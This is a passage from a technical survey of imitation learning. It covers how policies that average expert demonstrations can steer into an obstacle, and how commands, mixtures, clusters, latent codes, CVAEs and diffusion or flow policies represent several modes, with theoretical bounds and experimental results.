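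This caution guarantees that, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leaders, the learner never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, except when it asks. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. This bound penalises undemonstrated actions much as reverse KL does, and Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound on the reverse KL divergence itself.

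They also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time, and that the true model stays among the top-ranked models throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator also stays unlikely under the learner. Unlike earlier theory, these results don't require the environment to restart after a mistake. The models can also depend on the whole history of a run, so they can represent a driver who picks a side and keeps to it.

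The numerical bound for unlikely events is extremely weak, though. With three actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 500 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10 to the power of minus 5 million, so it guarantees nothing about realistic rare accidents. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

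Their simulation results were far better than the bound. A learner with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to three clients who wanted variety but would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help roughly 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The true demonstrator was among the candidates, which is the theory's most important assumption.

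The other assumptions also matter on a road. The designer has to set α well below w without knowing w. The world has to respond to an action the same way, whoever chose it. The bounds grow with the number of possible actions, so a continuous steering angle has to be divided into a finite set. A human driver would have to answer within a fraction of a second.

Cohen and colleagues concede that including the true demonstrator among the candidate models is infeasible in many settings. If every candidate were a single bell curve centred on the obstacle, all the leading models would assign the highest probability to driving at it. The learner queries the demonstrator only when its models' predictions differ, so it would drive at the obstacle without querying first.

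## Telling the strategies apart with commands, categories and latent codes

A regression policy averages the expert's actions at the obstacle because nothing in its input determines which way the expert went. Designers can add the missing information to the input, or build a policy that first picks a strategy and then computes an action for it.

### Adding the missing command

At an intersection, the policy's input doesn't include where the driver means to go. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla et al., 2018) adds this information as a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next intersection". The recordings must include the command along with the images and controls, and a passenger or route planner supplies it during a drive. One version of the network takes the command as an extra input. Another uses it to select one of several output branches, each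 trained only on demonstrations with its own command.

The loss can still be squared error. With c for the command, the variance of the expert's actions splits into two parts:

Var(A | s) = E[ Var(A | s, c) ] + Var( E[A | s, c] ).

The first part is the spread among experts who had the same command, and the second is the spread between the averages for different commands. Giving the policy the command c removes the second part from the minimum loss. With the commands "pass left" and "pass right", the minimum loss at the obstacle falls from 2.25 m² to zero, and the policy outputs −1.5 or +1.5 m depending on the command.

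Wrong labels bring back some of the averaging. Runs labelled "left" that went right pull the output towards the obstacle, just as a minority of experts on the other side does. The vehicle collides once these mislabelled runs exceed one sixth of the runs with that label.

A command also resolves only the choice it specifies. A car told to "turn left" may still meet a parked van that some experts passed on the left and others on the right, and a regression policy can average the two and steer toward the van. If the left side is blocked, a policy told to "pass left" may try to do so anyway, because the experts in its demonstrations could always pass on the left when given that command.

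### One convention for every demonstrator

An engineer who controls the recording can remove the choice by telling every demonstrator to pass on the left. The policy then needs no command when it runs.

The convention has to be one that a continuous policy can follow. "Always pass on the left" works, but "pass on whichever side you are already on" switches sides abruptly at the centre line, which a continuous policy cannot reproduce.

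If the runs are already recorded, the engineer can discard those that broke the convention, which is half of them if the split is even. If the scene is symmetrical, the engineer can mirror the right-hand runs instead, but any traffic in the mirrored images then drives on the wrong side of the road. Either way, the policy has no demonstration to learn from for situations where only the right side is open.

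### Asking a person when two policies disagree

Labelling every run takes a lot of work if the ambiguity lasts only a moment. *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Sensor Policy Fusion for Robot Navigation*, a master's thesis by Bootsma, describes a method called LIRA-SPF that requests help only at ambiguous moments. The robot has a camera and a LIDAR (a laser rangefinder), with a separate trained policy for each. In one test, the camera policy follows a black line on the floor but cannot distinguish the line from a black obstacle standing on it. The LIDAR policy detects the obstacle but not the line. A third policy, the novice, receives both sensors' readings and has to learn when each matters.

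At every step, the two single-sensor policies each propose a velocity. The method counts a policy as active if its recent proposals have varied by more than a threshold, on the assumption that its sensor has picked up something relevant. If only one policy is active, the robot follows it, the novice learns from its action, and the method alerts the person. If both are active and their proposals differ by no more than about 10% of the range of actions, the robot uses their mean. If they differ by more, the robot slows down and asks the person for feedback.

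This method averages proposals only when they already nearly agree. This rule is sensible at the road obstacle, where safe proposals on opposite sides are always at least 2 m apart, so any threshold below 2 m would stop the method from averaging them.

In a simulated line-following task with obstacles, the person supplied an average of 59 labels per training session over ten sessions with Bootsma's method, compared with 156.5 with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person takes over whenever they see fit. The comparison somewhat favours Bootsma's method because it leaves out the labels a person supplied to train the two single-sensor policies. In a smaller test, those policies had needed 210 and 270 labels, compared with 30 for the novice.

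The disagreement in these experiments is between sensors, and nobody had to reconcile two human styles. One could train a policy for each demonstrator and compare the policies, but the person answering the questions would need to be consistent. If they said "left" one day and "right" the next, a novice trained by regression would average the answers. The method also fails to trigger a question when both policies make the same mistake.

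### Mixtures of Gaussians

The remedies so far change the data. Bishop's *mixture density network*, which he tested on the two-link arm, changes the output. Instead of one bell curve the network outputs several, and for each component k it computes a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a width σ_k from the observation. The weights add up to 1, and the policy's distribution is

π(a | s) = Σ_k w_k(s) N(a; μ_k(s), σ_k(s)²),

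where N is the Gaussian density. Training still maximises the probability of the expert's actions. With two components at the obstacle, the best fit has weights of one half and means of −1.5 and +1.5 m.

The policy then needs a rule for turning this distribution into one action. It can choose a component at random, in proportion to the weights, and sample from it, or it can take the mean of the component with the largest weight. Either rule takes the vehicle round the obstacle. But a programmer who wants a single best prediction may take the mean of the whole mixture, Σ w_k μ_k, which is the conditional mean that training with squared error would have given. The vehicle then drives into the centre of the obstacle, even though the network has represented both routes correctly. Ghahramani's mixture model for the three-joint arm failed in the same way when he used its conditional mean.

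An ordinary validation test on held-out demonstrations at the obstacle would favor the mixture's mean, which leads to a crash, because its squared error is half that of committing to either route.

The designer also has to choose the number of components. If experts use three routes and the network has two components, either one component must stretch across two routes or a route is left out. Even with enough components, training can place two of them on the same route. A component can also shrink onto a single recorded action, where its density and the likelihood grow without limit, so implementations usually set a minimum width.

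### Bins, and the steering of one expert with the speed of another

Another approach is to divide the range of actions into bins and treat the choice of bin as a classification problem. Paths from −2 to +2 m could fall into twenty bins of 20 cm each. The network outputs a probability for every bin, and the standard loss is lowest when these probabilities match the experts' frequencies. The bins in the middle of the obstacle then get a probability near zero, without any assumption about the number of modes. One drawback is a rounding error of up to half a bin. Another is that the loss ignores distance, so it penalises a prediction in the neighbouring bin as much as one on the far side of the road. Averaging the bins by probability also produces the mean again, as it did for the car speeds that Jaeger and colleagues tested.

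Actions with several parts are harder to handle, because a programmer may give steering and speed separate sets of bins and sample each independently. In the oncoming-car example, half the experts brake and stay in lane, and half accelerate and pull out. The policy learns a probability of one half for each speed and each steering choice, so half of its samples combine one expert's speed with another's steering. If a share p of the experts brakes and stays in lane, the mismatched share is 2p(1 − p), which is still 18% when nine experts in ten agree. The mismatched share grows quickly with more dimensions. For an arm with seven joints and two equally common ways to reach a target, only one sample in 64 takes all seven joint angles from the same solution.

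Choosing the most likely bin in each dimension avoids this when there are two strategies and one is clearly more common, but it can fail when there are three. Suppose 40% of the experts brake and stay in lane, 30% accelerate and pull out, and 30% hold their speed and pull out. The most likely speed choice is to brake and the most likely steering choice is to pull out, a combination that none of the experts used.

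A single set of bins for whole actions would solve the problem, but seven joints with 256 bins each give about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Designers can use a shorter list of complete actions, as Jiang and colleagues do with whole driving paths. Alternatively, the network can choose one dimension at a time and feed each choice into the next, so that after "accelerate" the probability of "stay in lane" is close to zero. This slows the policy down because it takes one step per dimension.

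### Clusters with offsets

*Behavior Transformers* combines categories with regression. Before training, the k-means clustering algorithm groups all the recorded actions into k clusters, each with a centre. Each cluster contains whole actions, so steering and speed stay together. The network, a transformer that reads the last several observations, then outputs a probability and a correction, or *offset*, for each cluster. The policy samples a cluster and adds its offset to its centre. At the obstacle, it might pick the centre at −1.5 m and add an offset of 0.08 m to get −1.42 m, the value that suited this particular driver's approach.

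During training, the classification part learns to predict which cluster the expert's action belongs to. The regression part corrects only the offset for that cluster, so a demonstration on the right doesn't affect the left-hand offset. This prevents averaging between clusters but not within them. With a single cluster (k = 1), the method is plain regression.

Because the clusters come from the whole dataset, they may miss a small gap that matters. Suppose the recordings also contain many turns that end 10 m to the left or right. With k = 3, the clusters centre on −10, 0 and +10 m, and both routes round the obstacle fall into the middle one. Minimising squared error then brings the middle offset to zero, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. A fourth cluster would separate the routes, but a designer would have to know the gap was there or test several values of k.

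### Codes that a second network can recognise

Clusters describe individual actions, but a strategy usually lasts for a whole run. A *latent code* is an extra input that represents the strategy. The recordings do not contain this input, so the difficulty is getting it to acquire a meaning during training.

InfoGAIL, the method of Li and colleagues, draws a code c at random at the start of each run and holds it fixed until the end. The policy π(a | s, c) receives it along with the observation. GAIL's objective alone gives the policy no reason to use c, and it may behave identically whatever the code. InfoGAIL therefore trains another network, Q, to infer the code from the policy's observations and actions, and rewards the policy when Q succeeds. The added reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the run τ:

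E[ log Q(c | τ) ] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

Here H(c) is the entropy of the code, which is log 2, or 0.69, for two equally likely codes. The bound reaches that value when Q infers the code with certainty every time. It is zero when Q can only give each code a probability of one half. (To save computation, Li and colleagues let Q see single observation–action pairs instead of whole runs.)

On the overtaking task, where GAIL had passed on the right and then swung left, InfoGAIL learned without labels to pass on a different side for each code, with a few exceptions. Q identified the correct side for 81.9% of the experts' observation–action pairs. K-means clustering managed 55.4%, barely above chance, and a convolutional network trained as a classifier reached 90.8%. Q's error rate of about 18% would be slightly too high for its inferred codes to serve as commands for a regression policy at the obstacle,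 where the limit is one sixth. Some of the errors may be harmless, since the two manoeuvres must look alike at times.

The driving results reflect both imitation and a constant reward that the policy earned for every step it stayed on the road without a crash. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the method's car drove slightly further than the human before crashing, but it used no latent code, so this result is not evidence that latent codes help.

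Codes can also be blended. On another task, experts took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane, and each code came to represent one lane. Li and colleagues then gave the policy half of each code, an input it had never had in training. The car took a path that was not in the demonstrations. They regard this as a sign of generalisation, and on an empty bend it may well be. At an obstacle, however, the same blend could again produce the average path, even though the policy had learned both modes.

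Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) concurrently developed a very similar method in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. If the network that infers the code has a high or rising loss, they warn, the policy is probably doing the same thing for every code. They suggest increasing the weight of the code reward, or adding noise to the discriminator's inputs so that its signal counts for less. They also try continuous codes, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of strategies. Continuous codes also make it easier to interpolate between skills, which is useful only if the behaviours in between are safe.

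### Codes learned from recordings alone

Both of those methods need a simulator in which the policy can practise. A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) learns a code from the recordings only. It consists of three parts:

- The *encoder* reads the observation and the action that the expert took, and outputs a distribution over codes.
- The *decoder* reads the observation and a code drawn from that distribution, and tries to reconstruct the action.
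- The *prior* is a distribution over codes that does not depend on the action. When the policy runs there is no expert action to encode, so it draws a code from the prior and passes it to the decoder.

The training loss is

reconstruction error + β × KL( encoder's distribution ‖ prior ).

The second term keeps the encoder's codes where the prior will later sample, and β sets its strength.

Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019) compared two kinds of latent code in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, using a simulated arm with four targets, one in each quarter of a table. The encoder took a whole demonstration as input. Behaviour cloning without labels or codes succeeded in 133 of 400 tests, 98 of them at the same target. With a four-dimensional Gaussian code drawn from the prior, the policy succeeded in 49.5% of tests. With a code limited to four discrete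 values, it succeeded in 98%, about as often as a policy trained on the true labels, and each value sent the arm to a different target.

The discrete code suited this task, which had exactly four strategies, and it left no intermediate codes to sample. Discrete codes aren't always so reliable. Datres and colleagues tested another discrete design, a vector-quantised autoencoder, on their navigation tasks. It did comparatively well with 16 routes, but at least one training run collapsed completely on an easier task with four. They suspect that single-stage training caused the collapse, and note that a successor to *Behavior Transformers* learns its discrete codes in a separate first stage.

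### How much information the code must carry

ACT (action chunking with transformers), a widely used policy for robot arms, has a Gaussian code of this kind and a decoder that outputs a chunk of actions. Datres and colleagues worked out when such a code can keep strategies apart. They measure information in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. A choice between two equally likely options carries log 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit.

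In the obstacle example, suppose the prior is a standard bell curve, and the encoder sends every left-hand run to its negative half and every right-hand run to its positive half. The encoder's distribution over each half is twice as dense as the prior there, so the KL term is exactly log 2. Dividing the prior among K equally common strategies likewise gives a KL term of log K.

Their Proposition 1 shows that no encoder can do it for less. Let ρ be the probability that the decoder, given the encoder's code, fails to reproduce the strategy in the demonstration. For K equally likely strategies, the information that the code carries about the action, beyond what the observation already determines, is at least

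log K − H_b(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1),

where H_b(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), provided that the decoder does no worse than random guessing. The proof follows the strategy through the network. The expert's action determines the strategy, the encoder turns the action into a code, and the decoder has only the code and the observation to go by. Information about the strategy can be lost at each step and never gained. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then gives the least information that is compatible with an error rate of ρ.

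If ρ is zero, the last two terms vanish and the code needs log K nats, which is 0.69 for two strategies, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen. Allowing errors in 10% of cases lowers this to 0.37 for two strategies and 0.95 for four.

### How regularisation removes it

Corollary 2 sets a ceiling. Take a policy of the same design whose encoder ignores the action and always outputs the prior. Its KL term is zero, and its loss is some constant C that does not depend on β. The best trained policy must have a loss of at most C. Its reconstruction error cannot be negative, so β times its KL term is at most C as well. The KL term is never smaller than the information in the code, and therefore

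information in the code ≤ C / β.

Doubling β halves the ceiling. Once the ceiling is below the value Proposition 1 requires, the policy cannot reach the chosen accuracy, no matter how long it trains.

On a task with two routes, C was 0.459, so 90% accuracy was impossible for β above 1.25. On a task with four routes, created by two successive choices, C was 0.347 and the limit on β was 0.365. Datres and colleagues then trained policies with a range of β values. The route error in the table is the share of demonstrations whose route the policy failed to reconstruct.

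| Routes | β | Information about the route (nats) | Route error | Success in test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.691 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.566 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.108 | 31% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.386 | 0% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.268 | 4% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.856 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

All higher values of β also gave zero information and zero success. With an empty code, the decoder is an ordinary regression policy. The inequalities held in every run. They rule out any β above the theoretical limit but don't guarantee that a lower one will work. With four routes, the code was already empty at 0.04, about a ninth of the limit.

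To choose β in practice, the paper recommends one trial run with a β low enough to keep the routes apart. If that run has reconstruction error R and KL term D, then at β = (C − R)/D ignoring the code would give no higher a loss than using it. The paper suggests setting β to half that value, which is 0.125 for two routes and 0.014 for four. Both values fit the table. Monitoring the KL term during training also takes little computation and can reveal a failing run. If the term settles below 0.37 on the two-route task, the run will miss 90% accuracy.

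### ACT's default setting

ACT's default β is 10, which Datres and colleagues conclude is likely to produce policies with one mode. On their two-route task, a β of 10 would limit the latent code to 0.046 nats of information, so the route error would be at least 35%. They say their experiments confirm this, although the highest values they tested were 5 for two routes and 1.5 for four. The code already carried no information at much lower values, so raising β to 10 is very unlikely to have restored any.

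These tasks are weaker evidence about ACT's own, because C is a training loss that depends on the task and on how the programmer scales the error. For example, summing the error over the 60 steps of a path instead of averaging it makes C 60 times larger and raises the ceiling by the same factor. A β of 10 can therefore be a severe penalty in one program and a mild one in another.

More directly, ACT produces one action per observation because it sets the code to zero, the centre of the prior, when it runs, instead of sampling one. Even a code that separated the strategies perfectly would therefore not give varied behaviour. In the obstacle example, zero is the boundary between the codes for left and right, which is the worst place for a continuous decoder.

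### Sampled codes that decode badly

A very low β can also cause failures. In the first row of the table, the code identified the route perfectly, yet 23% of the test runs failed. The KL term was 2.63 nats, far more than the 0.69 needed to identify the route. The excess is partly detail about individual paths and partly a mismatch between the codes the encoder produced and those the prior supplies. When the policy runs, the decoder therefore receives some codes unlike any it was trained on.

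Even with a perfect match, a continuous decoder must map some codes to actions between the expert routes. If its output moves steadily from −1.5 to +1.5 m as the code goes from −0.1 to +0.1, about 5% of codes drawn from a standard normal distribution lead to a collision. With more routes, there are more boundaries where this can happen. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the CVAE found nearly all the routes, but only 47% and 48% of its runs succeeded.

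One way to avoid the C/β ceiling is to drop the penalty on each demonstration's code and require only that the codes of all demonstrations together match the prior. Left-hand and right-hand runs can then occupy separate regions without penalty, and Corollary 2 no longer applies. In the navigation tests, this moved the problem to sampling from the prior. With one such method, 72% of codes from the encoder decoded to valid paths, but only 57% of codes sampled from the prior did, compared with 65% and 61% for the ordinary CVAE. Using a trained flow model as the prior did better, with 70% and 64%.

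Matching the codes overall can also pair a code with the wrong situation. Datres and colleagues tested three versions of another such method on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, scored by how much of the block ended up on the target. All three reconstructed demonstrations about equally well from the encoder's codes. The overlap score was 0.0004 out of 1 with a fixed prior, 0.44 when the prior depended on the camera image, and 0.75 when training also matched codes and images jointly.

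## Diffusion and flow policies, and the samples that still fall between modes

Diffusion and flow policies have no encoder, so they avoid the CVAE's mismatch between encoded and sampled codes. They start with random numbers in the same shape as an action and adjust them step by step into an action.

### How flow matching turns noise into an action

To train a flow-matching policy, the program takes an expert action a from the recordings, draws noise u from a standard bell curve and picks a time t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two:

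a_t = (1 − t)u + t a.

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the expert's action at t = 1. It travels between them in a straight line, with velocity a − u. A network v_θ receives the mixture, the time and the observation s, and learns to predict this velocity by minimising

L(θ) = E[ ‖ v_θ(a_t, t, s) − (a − u) ‖² ].

To act, the policy draws fresh noise a₀ and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1:

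da_t/dt = v_θ(a_t, t, s).

The end point a₁ is the action. In practice, a computer calculates it in a finite number of steps. Datres and colleagues, for example, used 10.

The loss is a squared error, so the best prediction is still a conditional mean. This time, however, the network also sees a_t, which carries a trace of the expert's action that becomes clearer as t grows. At the obstacle, with noise measured in metres, the mean of the expert actions that could have produced a mixture x at time t is

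1.5 tanh( 1.5 t x / (1 − t)² ).

At t = 0 this mean is zero for every x, so all samples first drift towards the centre of the obstacle. For a mixture 0.2 m right of centre, the mean is 0.81 m at t = 0.5 and 1.5 m at t = 0.9. The averaging fades as it becomes easier to tell from the mixture which side the expert took.

A network that learned this formula exactly would reproduce the two modes, moving all positive starting noise to +1.5 m and all negative noise to −1.5 m. Only a starting value of exactly zero, which has probability zero, would end at the centre.

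### Diffusion Policy

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced diffusion as a way to generate robot actions. Their network learns to recognise noise. The program adds noise ε of a randomly chosen level k to an expert's action chunk A⁰, and the network ε_θ minimises the squared error in predicting that noise from the noisy chunk, the level and the observation O. When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and repeats

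A^(k−1) = α( A^k − γ ε_θ(O, A^k, k) + fresh noise ),

where α, γ and the amount of fresh noise follow a fixed schedule. Each repetition removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise.

Chi and colleagues interpret each repetition as a noisy step downhill on an energy surface, like the one searched by Florence and colleagues' implicit policy. A diffusion policy learns only the slope of that surface, so it does not need the counter-examples that can make training an implicit policy unstable.

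At the obstacle, the surface would have a valley on each side. The starting noise largely determines which valley a sample falls into, and the noise added during sampling lets some samples change valleys. In Push-T, the simulated task with the T-shaped block, there was a position from which the robot could go round the block on either side. Chi and colleagues found that their policy used both sides and kept to one within each run. A recurrent network with a Gaussian-mixture output and an implicit policy both favoured one side, and *Behavior Transformers* did not keep to either.

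Across 15 tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of 46.9%. This figure combines the benefit of representing several modes with other benefits.

Minimising the diffusion loss also minimises a bound on the forward KL divergence, so it discourages samples between modes only indirectly, as behaviour cloning does.

### A continuous map has to cross the gap

The sampler applies a continuous network a finite number of times, so the final action is a continuous function of the noise. If one noise value sends the vehicle left and another sends it right, some value between them sends it into the centre of the obstacle. The same argument showed that a regression policy hits the obstacle from some starting position, but a generative policy can draw a noise value that causes a collision from any start.

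The risk of sampling an action between modes depends on how steeply the action changes with the noise. A map has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the noise by one unit never moves the action by more than L, so the noise must move by at least D/L for the action to cross a gap of width D. With two equally common modes, the interval of noise values that produces these in-between actions is centred on zero, where the bell curve is highest.

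If L/D is 10, the interval is at least 0.1 wide and contains about 4% of all samples. If L/D is 2, it is at least 0.5 wide and contains about 20%. Only the middle 2 m of the 3 m gap at the obstacle is dangerous, so at least 2.7% of samples collide when L/D is 10, and at least 13% when it is 2. When 90% of experts pass on one side, the interval moves to rarer noise values, and at an L/D of 10 it contains 1.8% of samples instead of 4%.

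Keeping the cost down to 1% for equal modes takes an L/D of about 40, or 120 m of sideways movement per unit of noise. For comparison, an exact model of experts who vary by 10 cm around each route would have a slope of more than 10⁴⁷ at the centre. A sampler can build up a steep slope gradually, because the stretching in successive steps multiplies. Ten steps that each stretch distances by 26% stretch them tenfold overall. (With too few steps, the sampler can go back to producing averages.)

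A diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can still produce actions between modes. The action is a continuous function of all the random numbers the sampler draws, and any set of those numbers can be changed gradually into any other. A sampler that reaches two separate modes must therefore also produce some actions between them.

### Mode interpolation in image models

Researchers measured these in-between samples first in models unrelated to robots. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They drew 100 million samples from the model so that rare events would show up. Some samples fell between neighbouring peaks, where the true distribution has almost no probability.

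Samples that fell between modes became rarer with more training data and more sampling steps. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 peaks, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues examined the *score*, the gradient of the log probability, which sets the direction in which the sampler moves. Between two peaks, the true score jumps sharply in the last stages of sampling, because a sample just left of the midpoint should go left and one just right of it should go right. The network had learned a smoothed version of this jump. When the researchers ran the same sampler with the true score, no in-between samples appeared, so the fault was in the learned score.

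Moving one peak from 3 to 4 reduced the number of samples in the widened gap. Under the D/L rule, a wider gap should contain more samples only if L stays fixed, and a trained network's steepness can change with the data. Peaks that are further apart also become distinguishable at higher noise levels, so the sampler has more steps to move a sample away from the middle. This probably explains the decrease, though the experiment did not isolate the effect.

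Aithal and colleagues also found the effect in images. They trained a model on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its output repeated a shape. Here the blending happened in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated some hands with extra or missing fingers. The researchers suggest the same cause, but they couldn't repeat the control because they had no true score for hands.

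In an experiment where each new model was trained on the previous model's samples, samples between the peaks became more common with each generation. After 20 generations, the 25 peaks had almost merged into one. A team that retrains a robot policy on its own runs may face a similar risk if it does not filter out the failures.

### How many strategies a smooth map can reach

Datres and colleagues extended the continuity argument to any number of modes and dimensions. They count a mode as represented if the policy gives it a probability above some threshold τ. Their Proposition 2 states that the number N of represented modes satisfies

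N ≤ 1 + ⌊ [ 2( √(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1 ) / ( √(2π) τ ) ] × L/Δ ⌋,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from noise to action, Δ is the narrowest gap between modes, Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard bell curve and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The proof uses the regions of noise that lead to each mode. Two actions in different modes are at least Δ apart, so the noise values that produce them are at least Δ/L apart. Each region can therefore have a margin of almost Δ/(2L) around it without touching another region's margin. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the total probability of a region and its margin, in any number of dimensions. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, which limits the number of modes.

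For a threshold of 1%, the factor in square brackets is about 545, so the bound rules out very little. It would allow a policy to represent 16 modes with an L/Δ as low as 0.03. The bound does not indicate how many samples would then fall in the gaps.

Corollary 3 covers that. If B is the probability that the policy's action lies outside every mode, then

L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where φ is the density of the bell curve. To give each of two modes more than 1% while keeping B to 1%, a policy needs an L/Δ of at least 1.3. It needs at least 4 for four modes and 20 for sixteen. These are minimum requirements, and for two equal modes the corollary gives only about half the cost of the one-dimensional calculation.

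### Tests on navigation tasks

In the same paper, Datres and colleagues measured flow-matching policies on four simulated navigation tasks. From one starting picture, they drew 4,096 noise samples and picked 100 pairs that led to valid paths on different routes. For each pair, they moved from one noise sample to the other along a grid of 101 points and recorded how abruptly the path changed. Dividing the steepest change by the distance between routes gives an estimate of L/Δ.

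| Task | Routes | L/Δ needed to keep B to 1% | Measured L/Δ | In-between fraction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The in-between fraction comes from these interpolations, and the success rate comes from ordinary samples. On the two easy tasks, the policy switched routes abruptly and almost every path was valid. On the 16-route tasks, it reached all or nearly all the routes, but more than half of its samples were invalid. Diffusion policies with 100 denoising steps showed the same pattern, with measured values of 7.7, 20.6, 3.5 and 2.1.

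The measured L/Δ is a lower bound, because the method can miss a steeper change elsewhere. On Circle, the switch fell between neighbouring grid points, so a finer grid might have given a higher figure. If the measured values for Radial and Corridor were exact, the corollary would require only about 8% and 11% of samples to fall outside the modes, but 53% and 59% did.

Some of these failures may not come from crossing between routes. A path also counted as invalid if it clipped an obstacle or ended too far from the goal, and ordinary imprecision is more likely to cause that when 16 routes lie close together. The low-sensitivity tasks also had the most routes, so the effects of sensitivity and the number of routes cannot be separated with only four tasks.

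Generating actions directly had no clear advantage over latent codes here. Averaged over three training runs, flow matching succeeded in 49% of tests on Radial and 44% on Corridor, while diffusion succeeded in 44% and 41%. Both methods' results were close to the CVAE's.

### Policies that give up a mode instead

A policy can avoid sampling between modes by collapsing to one of them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* finds this kind of collapse on several tasks and traces how it arises on Push-T.

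The paper compares ten trained networks with an exact denoiser calculated from the recorded action chunks. With the same sampler, the exact denoiser pushed the block clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. Each of the ten networks collapsed to one direction, even though every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. The direction differed between networks, which rules out a built-in preference for one side. From the same 256 noise samples, the exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different expert chunks, compared with an average of 2.6 for the networks.

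Here the problem was a missing mode, and replacing the learned function with the exact one removed it, as in the image experiments. The paper's explanation again starts with averaging. Robot actions have few dimensions and lie close together, so noisy versions of the two strategies overlap over a wide range of noise levels. Where they overlap, the correct prediction is their average, and the network has to learn exactly how they separate as the noise falls. If it learns too weak a separation, a small accidental bias from training can send almost every sample to the same strategy.

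A measurement supports this. At the noise level where the strategies begin to separate, moving the noisy input from one strategy towards the other changed the exact denoiser's predicted action by 4.29, but changed the trained networks' predictions by only 0.24.

The paper's remedy changes how training pairs actions with noise. Standard training pairs them at random, so similar noise can go with a left-hand run in one batch and a right-hand run in the next. The remedy draws noise the same way but assigns it within each batch to minimize the total distance between actions and noise. At the obstacle, left-hand runs would mostly get negative noise and right-hand runs positive noise, without anyone labelling the sides. The remedy raised the measured change from 0.24 to 1.93. On three simulated tasks with two strategies, the share of runs that used the rarer strategy grew by a factor of 6.0 to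 14.6, while success on the common one stayed almost the same.

Diffusion and flow policies can represent both modes, but the network still maps noise to actions continuously, so some samples land between the modes. Fewer land there when the map is steeper in that region.

These results seem to conflict with the two-sided Push-T behaviour that Chi and colleagues reported, but the tests differed. Chi and colleagues showed their best-performing checkpoint at one chosen position, while the later paper started with the block turned 180° from its target and repeated the training ten times. A policy may well keep both modes in one situation and lose one in another.

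### Robot policies after 2024

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, and many generate their actions by diffusion or flow matching. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the continuity argument to them. It defines an action hallucination as a sampled action that is physically invalid in the robot's current state. In a demonstration with a diffusion model trained on two modes, noise from the boundary between the two modes' regions produced forbidden actions. The rate of such actions could rise roughly in proportion to the number of modes covered, and was higher for smoother maps from noise to actions.

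By contrast, *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) reports cup-grasping experiments in which the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training action sequences every time. It did so even when the cup was midway between training positions or outside the trained range, and when distracting objects were added. A policy that acts as a lookup table like this switches sharply between stored actions and should rarely produce one in between. But the experiments varied the cup's position, not the experts' strategy. When the cup is midway between two trained positions, the right action may also be in between, and a policy that only replays recordings cannot produce it.

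The amount of data may influence which behaviour appears. In *IMLE Policy*, Rana, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on only 20 samples of a function with several branches, and it fitted the function poorly even with 100 denoising steps. On Push-T, the diffusion policy tended to favour one side when the robot started near an edge of the block.

Their alternative produces an action in a single pass through the network. For each expert action a_i, taken at observation s_i, training draws m noise samples z_j and generates an action G(z_j, s_i) from each. It then moves only the closest one towards the expert's action, minimising

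Σ_i min_j d( a_i, G(z_j, s_i) ),

where d is a distance. A demonstration on the left therefore pulls on a sample that is already near the left, and a demonstration on the right pulls on another, so they do not draw the same output to the middle. Rana and colleagues report that the method matched the performance of their baselines with 38% less data on average.

The minimum gives every demonstration a nearby sample, but some samples can still be far from any demonstration. If noise produces an action that leads to the middle of the obstacle, that action may never be the closest to a demonstration, so training may never correct it. Rana and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding candidates already within a set distance of the expert's action, so that training adjusts others. Their network is also continuous, so if it covers separate modes, some noise must still produce actions between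 them.

### Detecting a sample that is about to land in between

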